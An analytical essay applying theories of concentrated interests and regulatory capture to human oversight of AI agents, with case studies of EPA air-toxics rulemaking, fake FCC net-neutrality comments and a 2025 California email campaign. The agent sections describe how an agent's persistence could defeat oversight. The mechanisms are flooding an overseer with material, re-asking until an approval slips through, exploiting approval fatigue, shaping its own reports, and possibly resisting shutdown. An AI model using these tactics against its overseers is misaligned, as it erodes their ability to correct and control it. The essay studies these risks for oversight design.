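# Tireless AI agents and part-time human overseers: lessons from the politics of concentrated and diffuse interests

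## Concentrated interests, diffuse interests and the limits of attention

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human input between steps. Its overseer is whoever may approve, refuse, correct or stop what it does, such as a user, a manager, a software maintainer or, in some cases, a public authority. The agent can work on one goal at any hour, for as long as someone pays for the computing, while the overseer has other work and needs sleep. This creates an attention asymmetry, in which one party can consistently spend more effort pressing a matter than the other can spend checking it.

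In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. Should the agent come back for the user's consent, and if so, when and how often? The task might involve thousands of prices, orders and advertisements. Delegating would save the user little work if they checked them all, but without checking any they would have only nominal oversight.

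Political scientists have long studied an older version of this imbalance. A concentrated interest is a party or small group with a large stake per member. A diffuse interest is a large group whose members each have a small stake, even if the total is large. In a dispute over a tariff, a subsidy or a safety rule, the concentrated side follows every step, while the diffuse side does not. The theory predicts that the concentrated side will often win, even when the diffuse side has more to lose and most of the votes.

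### Olson's logic of collective action

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups will fail to act on a common interest unless something else pushes them, even if every member is rational and they all agree on what they want and how to get it. Many earlier writers on pressure groups had assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. An example with invented numbers shows why large groups can fail to do so.

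Suppose a regulator proposes a rule that would bring one firm $10 million and cost a million households $20 each. Anyone may read the docket, the official file of the rulemaking, and add a comment to it. Following the docket closely enough to write a useful comment takes $300 worth of time, whoever does it.

A party that looks only to its own money attends when *p* × *s* is greater than *c*, where *s* is its stake, *c* is the cost of attending, and *p* is the amount by which attending raises the chance of the outcome it wants. Spending $300 is worthwhile for the firm if it raises the chance of success by more than 3 in 100,000. The firm could spend that sum a hundred times and use only 0.3 per cent of what it stands to gain. A household that attends loses $280 even if its comment is certain to stop the rule. So the firm attends and no household does, although the households together lose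 $20 million, twice the firm's gain.

The households could solve their problem by each contributing three hundredths of a cent to pay one person to follow the docket. But a household that contributes nothing still keeps its $20 if the others succeed, and its own contribution will not decide whether they do. Each household therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means leaving others to pay for an effort that benefits everyone.

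Small stakes and free-riding are separate obstacles, and the example contains both. If each household stood to lose $2,000, attending would be worthwhile for any household that could improve the odds by more than 15 percentage points. But each would still prefer that a neighbour spend the $300, and once a few good comments have been filed, another improves the odds very little.

Olson gave three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member's share of the benefit shrinks, any one member or handful of members is less likely to gain enough to cover the cost alone, and organising costs more. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would cover the whole cost if necessary, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether a given member contributes. A latent group has power that it does not use. The firm in the example is a simpler case, since it shares its gain with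 nobody. Even if twenty firms divided the $10 million equally, each would have $500,000 at stake. Real industries often come close to this. Of 421 trade associations in metal products that the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider counted, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

Some large groups do organise, usually by offering members something that outsiders cannot have. The American Medical Association gave doctors a technical journal and help against malpractice suits, and on Olson's account its political power was a by-product of those services. Consumers have found no equivalent on that scale. Olson observed in *collective action* (2008), an entry in an economics dictionary, that no major country has an organisation that works mainly for consumers and counts most of them as members.

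The 1965 book's closest parallel to the oversight of agents is the case of company shareholders. Together, they have the legal power to dismiss managers who run a large corporation for their own benefit, and good reason to do so. The typical shareholder does nothing, because the attempt would probably fail and most of the gain from success would go to other shareholders. The right to dismiss managers therefore does not give a shareholder a reason to watch them. Olson added that most attempts to overthrow a management come from people who want to run the company themselves.

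The theory has limits, some of which Olson stated. A single industry may get its tariff or tax break, but business as a whole is itself a large latent group, and Olson did not think it unusually powerful on questions that divide a whole country. Later theorists also qualified the claim that size is a handicap. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray showed in 2001 that a larger group can beat a smaller one if the burden on each member rises steeply enough with effort, because the larger group can divide the work so that each member does only a little. That cannot happen in the docket example, where taking part at all costs $300. How far the theory applies to a real proceeding depends a good deal on whether people can make small contributions and whether those contributions count.

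### Rational ignorance, capture and Wilson's table

Eight years before Olson explained why people do not act, another economist, Anthony Downs, explained why they do not inform themselves. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) pointed out that even free information takes time to absorb. A voter whose vote will almost certainly not decide the election gains almost nothing from knowing more, so for most citizens ignorance is a sensible response to their position rather than a sign of apathy. Lobbying demands far more knowledge than voting, because a lobbyist must design a policy, answer opponents and recognise an acceptable compromise. Few people have time to develop that expertise in more than one or two fields, and they choose the field their income comes from. A sugar producer, for example, earns a living from sugar but spends the proceeds on hundreds of things,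 each under its own rules. On Downs's account, government therefore favours producers even though consumers outnumber them. The people who supply information also choose which facts to include, so they can give a decision-maker a slanted picture using only true statements.

Regulatory capture is the steady shift of a regulator's decisions towards a special interest and away from the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, an article that opposes new laws written for particular technologies, quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is generally acquired by the industry and operates "primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as something politicians supply to industries in exchange for votes and money. The economist Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976. In his model, the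 regulator wants support from both producers and consumers. A higher price wins support from producers but loses some from consumers, so the regulator stops raising it when a further rise would lose as much support as it gained. The price usually settles between the competitive level and the monopoly level, so the industry benefits but doesn't get everything it wants. This makes capture harder to diagnose than the word suggests, because a captured regulator may still make concessions to consumers, and an industry may be satisfied with a rule simply because it is a good one.

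The political scientist James Q. Wilson doubted that capture was the norm. In the late 1970s he sent students into government agencies to test the economists' theories, according to *The Politics of Regulation*, Contemporary Thinkers' guide to the 1980 book that resulted. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs each fall on a few or on many, and named the four combinations. The examples below come from a teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

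| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | River and harbour works |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare |

The firm and the million households belong in the top row, where capture is most likely. The second row fits Stigler's theory less well, because governments do sometimes close loopholes against the wishes of the few who use them. This usually takes a political entrepreneur, someone who makes a career or a cause out of speaking for the many. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, noted that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy, so one programme can move between rows as amendments alter who bears the costs.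 A textbook chapter, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, objects that politics partly determines how costs and benefits are spread, and asks instead which sides have organised. Its example of a group that cannot organise is the future victims of gun violence, who do not yet know who they are. The chapter adds that politicians may still look after an unorganised public because they fear its anger at the next election.

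### Police patrols and fire alarms

An overseer who cannot watch everything has to decide how to watch. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz on how the United States Congress supervises government agencies, drew the standard distinction between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight. In police patrol oversight, legislators and their staff choose some of an agency's activities to examine, then read documents and hold hearings in the hope of finding or deterring violations. In fire alarm oversight, they give affected parties the means to complain, such as access to information and the right to challenge a decision in court, and step in when somebody does.

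Critics at the time accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it did so little patrolling. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress preferred alarms for good reasons. Patrols spend much of their time on conduct that nobody objects to and miss whatever lies outside the sample. With alarms, the people who complain do much of the searching, and a legislator who settles a complaint earns their gratitude.

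Olson's argument points to a weakness in the arrangement, which is that somebody has to notice the harm and think it worth reporting. The firm in the docket example would raise the alarm over a rule that cost it $10 million. A household that has lost $20 may never learn of the loss, and would not spend $300 complaining if it did. Alarms therefore work best for harms that fall heavily on someone identifiable. With an AI agent, a patrol might mean reading a sample of its logs, and an alarm might be a customer's complaint. A customer who receives the wrong goods will probably complain, but an agent that adds a few cents to every order may prompt no complaints, and only a patrol would find the overcharge.

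Patrols depend on human attention, which can fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. People become worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect called vigilance decrement. It affects even people who are trying to do the job well, such as a guard watching screens on which almost nothing happens.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. A person may follow the system's bad advice, or overlook a problem because the system gave no warning.

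The ignorance that Downs described also differs from a guard's fatigue. Downs's citizen decides that looking is not worth the trouble, and a larger stake would change that decision. A larger stake may help a tired guard only a little, because the guard is already looking.

### From lobbies to AI agents: an analogy to test

A lobby and an AI agent can both outlast the people who are supposed to check them, but for different reasons. In the terms of the docket example, the firm attends because its stake, *s*, is large, while an agent can attend because the cost of its effort, *c*, is close to zero. If an agent could make a serviceable attempt for three cents, a matter worth $20 would justify any attempt that improved the odds by more than 0.15 percentage points, and $300 would buy ten thousand attempts. Agents could then press relentlessly on matters too small to interest any lobby. The same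 saving might help the million households, who could send agents of their own.

AI agents also differ from lobbyists in their motives. Profit shares and fines work on people because people care about money. Kolt argues that such incentives do not transfer easily to AI agents, which pursue whatever goal their design and instructions give them. Kolt adds that the trouble with an agent is often incompetence rather than disloyalty. An agent that keeps rewording a request after a refusal may only be trying to finish its task, not to manipulate its overseer. Theories of lobbying assume a party that knows what it wants from the decision-maker, so they may explain the effects of an agent's persistence better than its causes.

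Agents differ from lobbies in two further ways, one favouring the agent and the other the overseer. An operator can copy an agent as often as the computing budget allows, whereas a lobby that needs a second expert has to find and pay one. Copies that share a goal may even escape the free-rider problem, since none of them has resources of its own to protect. But the overseer may be able to redesign the agent, narrow its permissions or switch it off, which no regulator can do to a trade association. It is uncertain how much this power helps in practice, because shutting down an agent can be expensive once important work depends on it, as Kolt notes, and some agents may be able to resist. Kolt considers using other AI agents as monitors promising but potentially perilous, because the monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch.

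Olson's argument about households depends on there being many of them, so it also needs care when applied to one person supervising one agent. If that person suffers all the harm from the agent's mistakes, they have nobody to free-ride on, but they still face Downs's question of whether another minute of checking is worth it. Free-riding returns when several reviewers share a queue and each assumes a colleague will read the difficult item, or when the mistakes harm strangers.

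Persistence might turn into influence in at least four ways: constant attendance, volume, repeated requests and reviewer fatigue. Each requires different evidence and probably a different remedy.

Constant attendance means being present at every stage, including the technical drafting and dull meetings that other parties skip. Whoever is always there supplies most of the facts and often the first wording, and can shape a decision without deceiving anyone. An AI agent would have a similar role if it wrote the plans, summaries and progress reports from which its overseer learns what it has been doing. In any real case, it is hard to separate the effect of being present from the effect of having the better argument.

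A party can influence a single decision by submitting a large volume of material. At the extreme, this becomes information capture, which is control over a decision gained by supplying more information than the decision-maker or opponents can process. The material need not be false, because the tactic works if the overseer runs out of time before reaching the part that matters, or if opponents lack the resources to answer it.

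In many approval systems, a party that is refused can keep asking until it gets an approval, which settles the matter. Suppose a careful reviewer wrongly approves a bad request 2 per cent of the time. If each attempt is reviewed independently, the request has a 64 per cent chance of getting through within fifty attempts. This calculation no longer holds if the reviewer remembers the earlier refusals or a rule limits how often a party may ask.

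AI agents often pause for an approval prompt, a request for a person's permission to take an action. Reviewers tire measurably as they answer many such prompts, even unrelated ones, and the resulting loss of scrutiny is called approval fatigue. Repeated requests can succeed even against a reviewer who never tires, because a small, steady error rate is enough. Fatigue raises that error rate, so a dangerous request that follows a long run of harmless ones may get through on its first attempt.

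## EPA air-toxics rules: influence by constant attendance

Constant attendance is hard to study because much of it happens in meetings and telephone calls that nobody has to record, but one set of American pollution rules left an unusually full record. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air emissions from more than a hundred categories of industry, from boat builders to coke ovens. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) counted contacts with the agency on ninety of the resulting rules, noting who made them and when. These rules are entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's scheme, because a few companies pay for slightly cleaner air that benefits many people.

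The EPA spent an average of about four years developing each proposed rule. It then published the text and took formal comments, usually for 60 to 90 days. It issued the final rule about a year and a half after the proposal. Anyone still unhappy could ask the agency to reconsider, or go to court.

### Ninety rules, counted contact by contact

Law students read the index of each rule's docket and recorded the letters, calls and meetings listed there, along with each one's date and the outside party's affiliation. The EPA logged a great many contacts from before a rule was proposed, but the law did not require it to, so the record is incomplete. Former EPA employees told the researchers that staff had not favoured either side in deciding what to log.

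| | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts per rule before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments per rule | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of all formal comments | 81% | 4% |
| Rules on which the side commented | 90 | about 43 |

Industry averaged 84 informal contacts per rule, not counting another 86 exchanges that followed formal EPA requests for information. Wagner and colleagues report that industry had at least 170 times as many informal contacts as public-interest groups, but their own averages give a ratio of 120 to one. They may have mistakenly added the two industry figures, which total 170. Public-interest groups filed no comments on about 47 of the 90 rules.

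The public did have some support from state regulators, who averaged nine informal contacts per rule before it was proposed. In a sample of 35 rules, the states that took a clear position mostly wanted more protection, though they often disagreed with one another.

The researchers measured influence using the EPA's published summary of the most significant comments on each proposal and its responses to them. The average rule drew 22 of these comments, and the agency changed the text in response to 13. Of these changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments also had more weakening changes (correlation 0.56).

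These figures on influence are less reliable than the counts of contacts. The EPA's accounts rarely name the commenter, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. They also could not separate large changes from small ones. Coders disagreed about some categories, and their reliability score for changes that favoured the public-interest side was 0.36, well below the researchers' target of at least 0.75.

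Attendance continued to matter after a rule became final. The EPA later revised 63 of the 90 rules, mostly without inviting comments. The political scientist Cary Coglianese, whose earlier work Wagner and colleagues draw on, described how a party that leaves early can lose what it has won. A rule on wood preserving drew comments from 267 individuals and groups, three of which later went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some of their points during the rulemaking but did not join the litigation, where other parties undid those gains.

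Public-interest groups were active at one other point, when the EPA missed its legal deadlines for issuing rules. The agency issued 66 of the ninety rules under court orders that followed lawsuits over these delays, and the researchers expect that public-interest groups brought most or all of those suits. Such a suit takes few resources because it only has to show that the law set a date and the agency missed it, which anyone can check. Spotting a weak emission limit, by contrast, takes an engineer. The suits may even have had a perverse effect, since an agency in a hurry depends more on whoever already has the data.

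### How information capture works

Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, had already proposed in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that such imbalances result from procedures that look like safeguards when considered individually.

An American agency must consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on how many comments a party can file or how long and technical they can be. Appeal courts, by contrast, restrict the length of a brief and even its font size. A company that files 300 pages does the work of writing them, but the agency and the company's opponents have to read them. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure".

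The courts make matters worse. Generally, only parties that filed comments may later sue, so lawyers advise their clients to raise every objection they can think of, in detail. Judges may send a rule back if the agency failed to address one of these objections properly. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, but courts have faulted agencies for explaining too little, never for explaining too much. Agencies therefore write long, defensive rules, which are harder for outsiders to follow.

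As the material piles up, opponents with little money drop out. The earlier docket example fixed the cost of attending, *c*, at $300, but in Wagner's account, one party's filings can raise *c* for everyone else. Suppose a small charity values its chance of improving a rule at $400. It will attend when *c* is $300, but not once technical appendices have raised *c* to $500, even though it cares about the rule as much as before. The expected benefit may also fall, because a dispute over monitoring intervals is hard to explain to donors.

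The charity's departure also harms the agency, which loses a critic that might have shown which of the company's claims were weak. If the charity never filed comments, it has probably also lost its right to sue. The agency then has a one-sided record and faces legal threats mainly from the company, so it has reason to give way on some points, though perhaps not all.

Much of the bargaining takes place before the public sees a proposal. A substantial change after publication can force the agency to hold a second comment round, so staff want the text nearly finished when it appears, and they talk early to the people who know the plants. One corporate official told Coglianese of spending about nine months on a 300-page document, including a draft regulation and technical data, which the company gave to the EPA before the agency had really begun. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact".

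Older theories of capture assumed that officials could be won over by campaign contributions or the promise of a job. Information capture can work on officials who dislike the result, as Wagner's shortened 2011 version of the article stresses, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate anything. It also differs from what Engstrom (2013) describes as "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's way of thinking. Four years of regular contact could plausibly have that effect too, and a docket index cannot show which process was involved.

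If an AI agent's reports grow too long to read, its overseer can impose a page limit, a remedy the EPA lacks. But the agent would then choose what to leave out, and the overseer might not know what was missing.

Wagner proposed several remedies for rulemaking. One would limit what participants may file. Another would have courts defer more to an agency when a balanced range of interests has taken part. A third would appoint advocates for the absent side, much as some states pay someone to represent utility customers.

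The imbalance also appears in well-known rules, so obscurity can't fully explain it. The Volcker Rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit, was among the best-known American reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec published an analysis of the meetings that five federal agencies held about the rule before proposing its text. Financial firms, their trade associations and their lawyers accounted for more than three-quarters of the meetings. The public sent roughly 8,000 letters to a council of regulators studying how to apply the rule, but most were copies of a form letter. Officials can learn from such letters that people care, but get little help in distinguishing a forbidden trade from a permitted one.

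Publicity may still bring in some expert opposition. Major newspapers covered only twelve of the ninety air-toxics rules. Public-interest groups filed an average of 9.7 comments per rule on those twelve and 1.4 on the others. But it is unclear whether the coverage prompted the comments or the reverse, because most of the articles appeared after the comment period had closed.

### What would prove capture

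The air-toxics counts show that industry took part far more than anyone else. That doesn't prove the rules were wrong, and the pattern has at least two innocent explanations.

One possible explanation is that industry had better evidence. Under the Clean Air Act, limits for existing plants generally had to be at least as strict as the average achieved by the cleanest 12 per cent, which the EPA could not work out without data from the companies. It made formal requests for information and also started more than a third of the informal written exchanges with industry, so a good part of the contact came at the agency's invitation. An EPA official told Coglianese that without such help the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 115 former EPA regulators valued comments that contained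 data and technical recommendations. If a company shows that a required monitor does not work in a brick kiln, the agency ought to drop the requirement, but the students who coded the changes would have counted that as a weakening.

The other explanation is that industry participates most in the rules that affect it most. Companies did file significantly more comments on rules that cost over $100 million a year, while public-interest groups did not. Large, complicated rules contain more to object to and more mistakes to fix, so comments and changes could be correlated even if no comment persuaded anyone. Consistent with this, weakening changes also became more common as *public-interest* comments increased, although public-interest groups were presumably not asking for them. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to the two sides' comments rising together.

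High stakes cannot fully explain industry's influence, though. Before rules were proposed, industry contacted the EPA no more often about costly rules than about cheap ones, and the EPA did not weaken the costly rules significantly more. The second finding also counts against the idea that comments drive changes, since costly rules drew more industry comments and so should have been weakened more. Party politics is not an obvious explanation either. Preliminary results suggest that the EPA was, if anything, more willing to weaken rules in response to industry comments under Bill Clinton than under George W. Bush.

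Evidence from other agencies makes it less likely that the air-toxics rules were a fluke. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined forty low-profile rules, ten from each of four agencies. Business supplied 57 per cent of the comments and public-interest groups 6 per cent. Changes in the final rules tended to favour business. This was a more direct test of influence than the air-toxics study, because it compared what commenters requested with what the agency did. But a business may get what it asked for because its argument was sound, or because the agency was already inclined to make the change.

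Other researchers have found less influence. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of eight rules found that agencies generally resisted major changes, and that the changes they made tended to favour commenters who supported the proposal. A 2026 study by Alexander Love, summarised by Tran and colleagues, covered 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did this to build a record that would stand up in court. This fits Wagner's claim that the law makes agencies spend effort on answering comments, but it suggests that agencies often answer comments in order to reject them.

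The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a 2013 collection he edited with the historian David Moss. Under this standard, a researcher who alleges capture should say what the public interest required and why, then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry. The researcher must also have evidence that the industry intended the shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. A rule that matches an industry's wishes is not enough on its own to prove capture.

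The Clean Air Act supplies a reasonable benchmark for the public interest, but the study mostly measured how far the rules moved from the EPA's own proposals. A proposal can be too strict, either by mistake or because the agency expects to be bargained down. Wagner and colleagues doubt that the EPA made its proposals too strict on purpose, because courts consider each objection separately and give an agency no credit for compromising with industry. They could not test this without the agency's earliest drafts.

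Court judgments come closer to the required proof. The 2011 article found six cases that had reached judgment, and environmental groups won in five of them. In some of its rules the EPA had, contrary to the statute, declined to limit a toxic pollutant because most plants had not yet found ways to control it. For those few rules, the statute provides a benchmark, and the EPA departed from it in industry's favour. Industry had been active, but deadline pressure or the EPA's own reading of the law might also explain the result. These cases also cannot be taken as representative of all ninety rules, because groups with small budgets presumably sue where they expect to win. Wagner's later study, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts had reviewed only 8 per cent of the rules.

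Industry's attendance probably influenced many details of the rules. Capture in Carpenter's sense is plausible for a handful of the rules and unproven for the rest. Part of the dispute is about definitions. If the volume of information changes a rule without anyone having planned it, Wagner would call that information capture, while Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture because they require intent. Wagner's definition is easier to apply to AI agents, whose intentions may be impossible to establish, because it requires only evidence that the overseer lost control of the decision.

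### Comments on AI regulation

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in the US government's consultations on AI. They gathered 40 dockets from ten federal agencies, including proposed rules and requests for information, and kept only those that had led to a published government response. The dockets held 13,698 comments. Removing submissions shorter than two pages, near-identical campaign letters and files with no readable text left 2,664. A language model then extracted every source that each comment cited.

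The study found that businesses cited fewer sources than most other commenters, which suggests they were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society organisations, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses, and only those from individuals cited fewer. Businesses relied mainly on websites and cited research articles 83 per cent less often. University commenters cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did.

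Of 779 commenters, 56 per cent also cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them made more than half of all such citations. Those 38 included companies, universities, trade associations and civil society organisations. Preprints (papers released before peer review) made up 42 per cent of the research cited, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments *alone* are a means of information capture. They suggest that the risk comes from a small set of organisations that repeatedly submit their own evidence, rather than from industry as a whole.

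That conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because Wagner's mechanism depends on the total amount of material that an agency and its critics must read, and the main comparison leaves out much of that effect by holding length constant. A long technical argument with no citations can take as much effort to answer as one with fifty. The study also counts trade associations separately from businesses, although the associations usually speak for them. Compared with businesses, associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate and government sources at more than twice the rate. The researchers note that this looks like a division of labour, in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case.

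The study also covers only written comments, so an AI company's meetings with officials would not appear in its data. In the air-toxics rules, industry's informal contacts before the proposal outnumbered its formal comments by more than two to one. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments had any influence, because many of the forty dockets have not yet produced a regulation.

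## Mass comments: from the FCC in 2017 to a California air board in 2025

Tran and colleagues left near-identical letters out of their study of comments on AI. Such letters usually come from a mass comment campaign, an organised effort to send many similar submissions to one docket. The letters seldom contain the technical detail that filled industry's filings on air toxics, so any influence they have must come mainly from their number.

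Officials have some reason to take the number of comments seriously. Most people with a small stake stay silent, as Olson predicted, so a comment that took an evening to write suggests that the writer cares a good deal. If an organiser writes the letter and each supporter only has to click, the effort of taking part, *c*, is close to zero, and officials learn what the supporter prefers but not how strongly. If the organiser sends letters without asking the people named on them, the number of letters shows only what somebody was prepared to spend.

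### The FCC's 22 million comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, proposed repealing its 2015 net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging extra for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press, 2021).

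Fake comments supported both sides. Broadband for America, a group whose listed members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against it. Investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million opposing repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. The FCC adopted the repeal, although slightly more than half of the fake comments opposed it.

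The industry's campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect consumers' contact details, to recruit real people. The attorney general, quoted in Law & Crime, described the main method, co-registration, in which an appeal to oppose net neutrality ran beside offers such as discounted children's films. The firms were supposed to file a comment in the name of anyone who accepted the appeal. But nearly every firm made up the responses instead, according to Insurance Journal (2023). They attached comments to names and addresses they already held, and one used details that hackers had stolen and posted online. One comment urging repeal carried the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years.

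According to internal documents, the industry wanted the comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported "his position". This suggests that the campaign's backers thought Pai had already decided and that the comments would help him defend the decision. I therefore doubt that the fake comments changed the result.

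Six lead generators settled with the authorities, three in 2021 and three in 2023.

| Firm | Fake comments in the FCC docket | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient | more than 840,000, made by firms it hired | $85,000 |

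The payments total about $5 million, but they had little to do with the number of fake comments. Opt-Intelligence paid roughly $2 per comment and Lead ID 2 cents. The broadband companies paid nothing. The attorney general criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. But she found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. The first settlements came more than three years after the repeal.

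In 2017 and 2018, LCX made up the consumer responses behind about 900,000 comments to two other agencies, the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management. Across all their campaigns, the lead generators also produced more than 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2021) argued that investigators had caught the FCC scheme because it was crude, and warned that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments at the same scale.

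### The South Coast vote on gas appliances

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit the nitrogen oxides that form smog. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that the rules would require zero-emission models to make up 30 per cent of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. Manufacturers would pay $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater, rising to $500 and $250 for sales over the limit. The rules were expected to prevent 2,490 premature deaths and 10,200 cases of asthma.

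An item on the board's agenda usually attracts fewer than ten comments. The proposed rules drew more than 20,000 opposing emails, and the board rejected them 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times later traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy software. Government Technology reprinted the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign and hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), the region's gas utility. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

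Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* describes several oddities that the district's staff found in the emails. Messages under different names had come from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Staff then contacted 172 of the apparent senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent letters and three said they knew nothing about them. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, later reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing the emails.

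Five replies are too few to establish how many of the 20,000 emails were unauthorised. Even in a random sample, three denials out of five would be consistent with a true share between about 15 and 95 per cent. A hundred random replies with the same split would have narrowed that range to roughly 50 to 70 per cent. But 97 per cent of the people contacted did not answer, and those who did may not be typical. People who never sent a letter might be especially keen to reply, and some who clicked a button months earlier might have forgotten doing so.

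CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about 4 per cent of them would have had to take part. Klink said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results in advance and met its targets early. Such a guarantee gives a contractor a reason to invent supporters if too few real ones come forward, as lead generators did in the FCC case. It does not show that CiviClick invented any.

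The campaign is the best-known American case of supposedly AI-generated public comment, but no one has shown that AI wrote any of the emails. The reprint's headline calls them AI-generated, but according to the article itself, AI's role is unclear. Clevinger has since told both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, although it offers clients AI that personalises messages. The Sierra Club's Dylan Plummer doubts the denial. The district examined the emails' language and metadata and reached no firm conclusion about AI, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

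In March 2026, 22 state and local officials wrote to California's attorney general and four district attorneys, asking them to investigate this campaign and a similar one aimed at another air regulator. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) announced the letter. (Astroturf is a campaign that an organisation pays for and disguises as a spontaneous popular movement.) Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun, and none appears to have been announced since.

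### Whether the emails changed the vote

Two months after the vote, Klink said in a sponsored article in a campaign-industry magazine that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but both the consultant and CiviClick stood to gain from that claim. Accounts from people inside the agency are better evidence, and they led the Los Angeles Times to conclude that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. But the emails could have influenced the decision without changing the result. To have defeated the rules, they must have moved at least two of the seven opponents, because one switched vote would have produced a 6–6 tie.

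Members gave other reasons for voting no. Janet Nguyen, a county supervisor, said at the meeting that the rules would raise the price of household appliances and that they "target people" rather than refineries or ports. V. Manuel Perez, another supervisor, cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses in a statement from his office. Members also worried about whether the electric grid could handle the extra demand.

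These explanations do not settle the question. Klink's campaign was also about cost, so a member persuaded by the emails would give much the same reason as one who had never opened them. The board was also under pressure from elsewhere. A coalition that included SoCalGas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Two days before the meeting, Antonio Villaraigosa, a candidate for governor, asked the board to reject the rules, as San Diego Voice & Viewpoint reported. On the day of the vote, the US Attorney in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the board adopted penalties on gas appliances. More than 200 people spoke for or against the rules at the meeting.

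Several board members were city or county politicians, and they may have cared more about objections from nearby city halls than about emails from strangers. After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider less stringent options, which suggests that at least some opponents objected more to the terms than to the aim. The emails probably reinforced already strong opposition, and they may have swayed a hesitant member, but the evidence does not show that the rules would have passed without them. Dated records of each member's position before and after the emails arrived would test this better than anyone's recollection.

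### What agencies owe to a million letters

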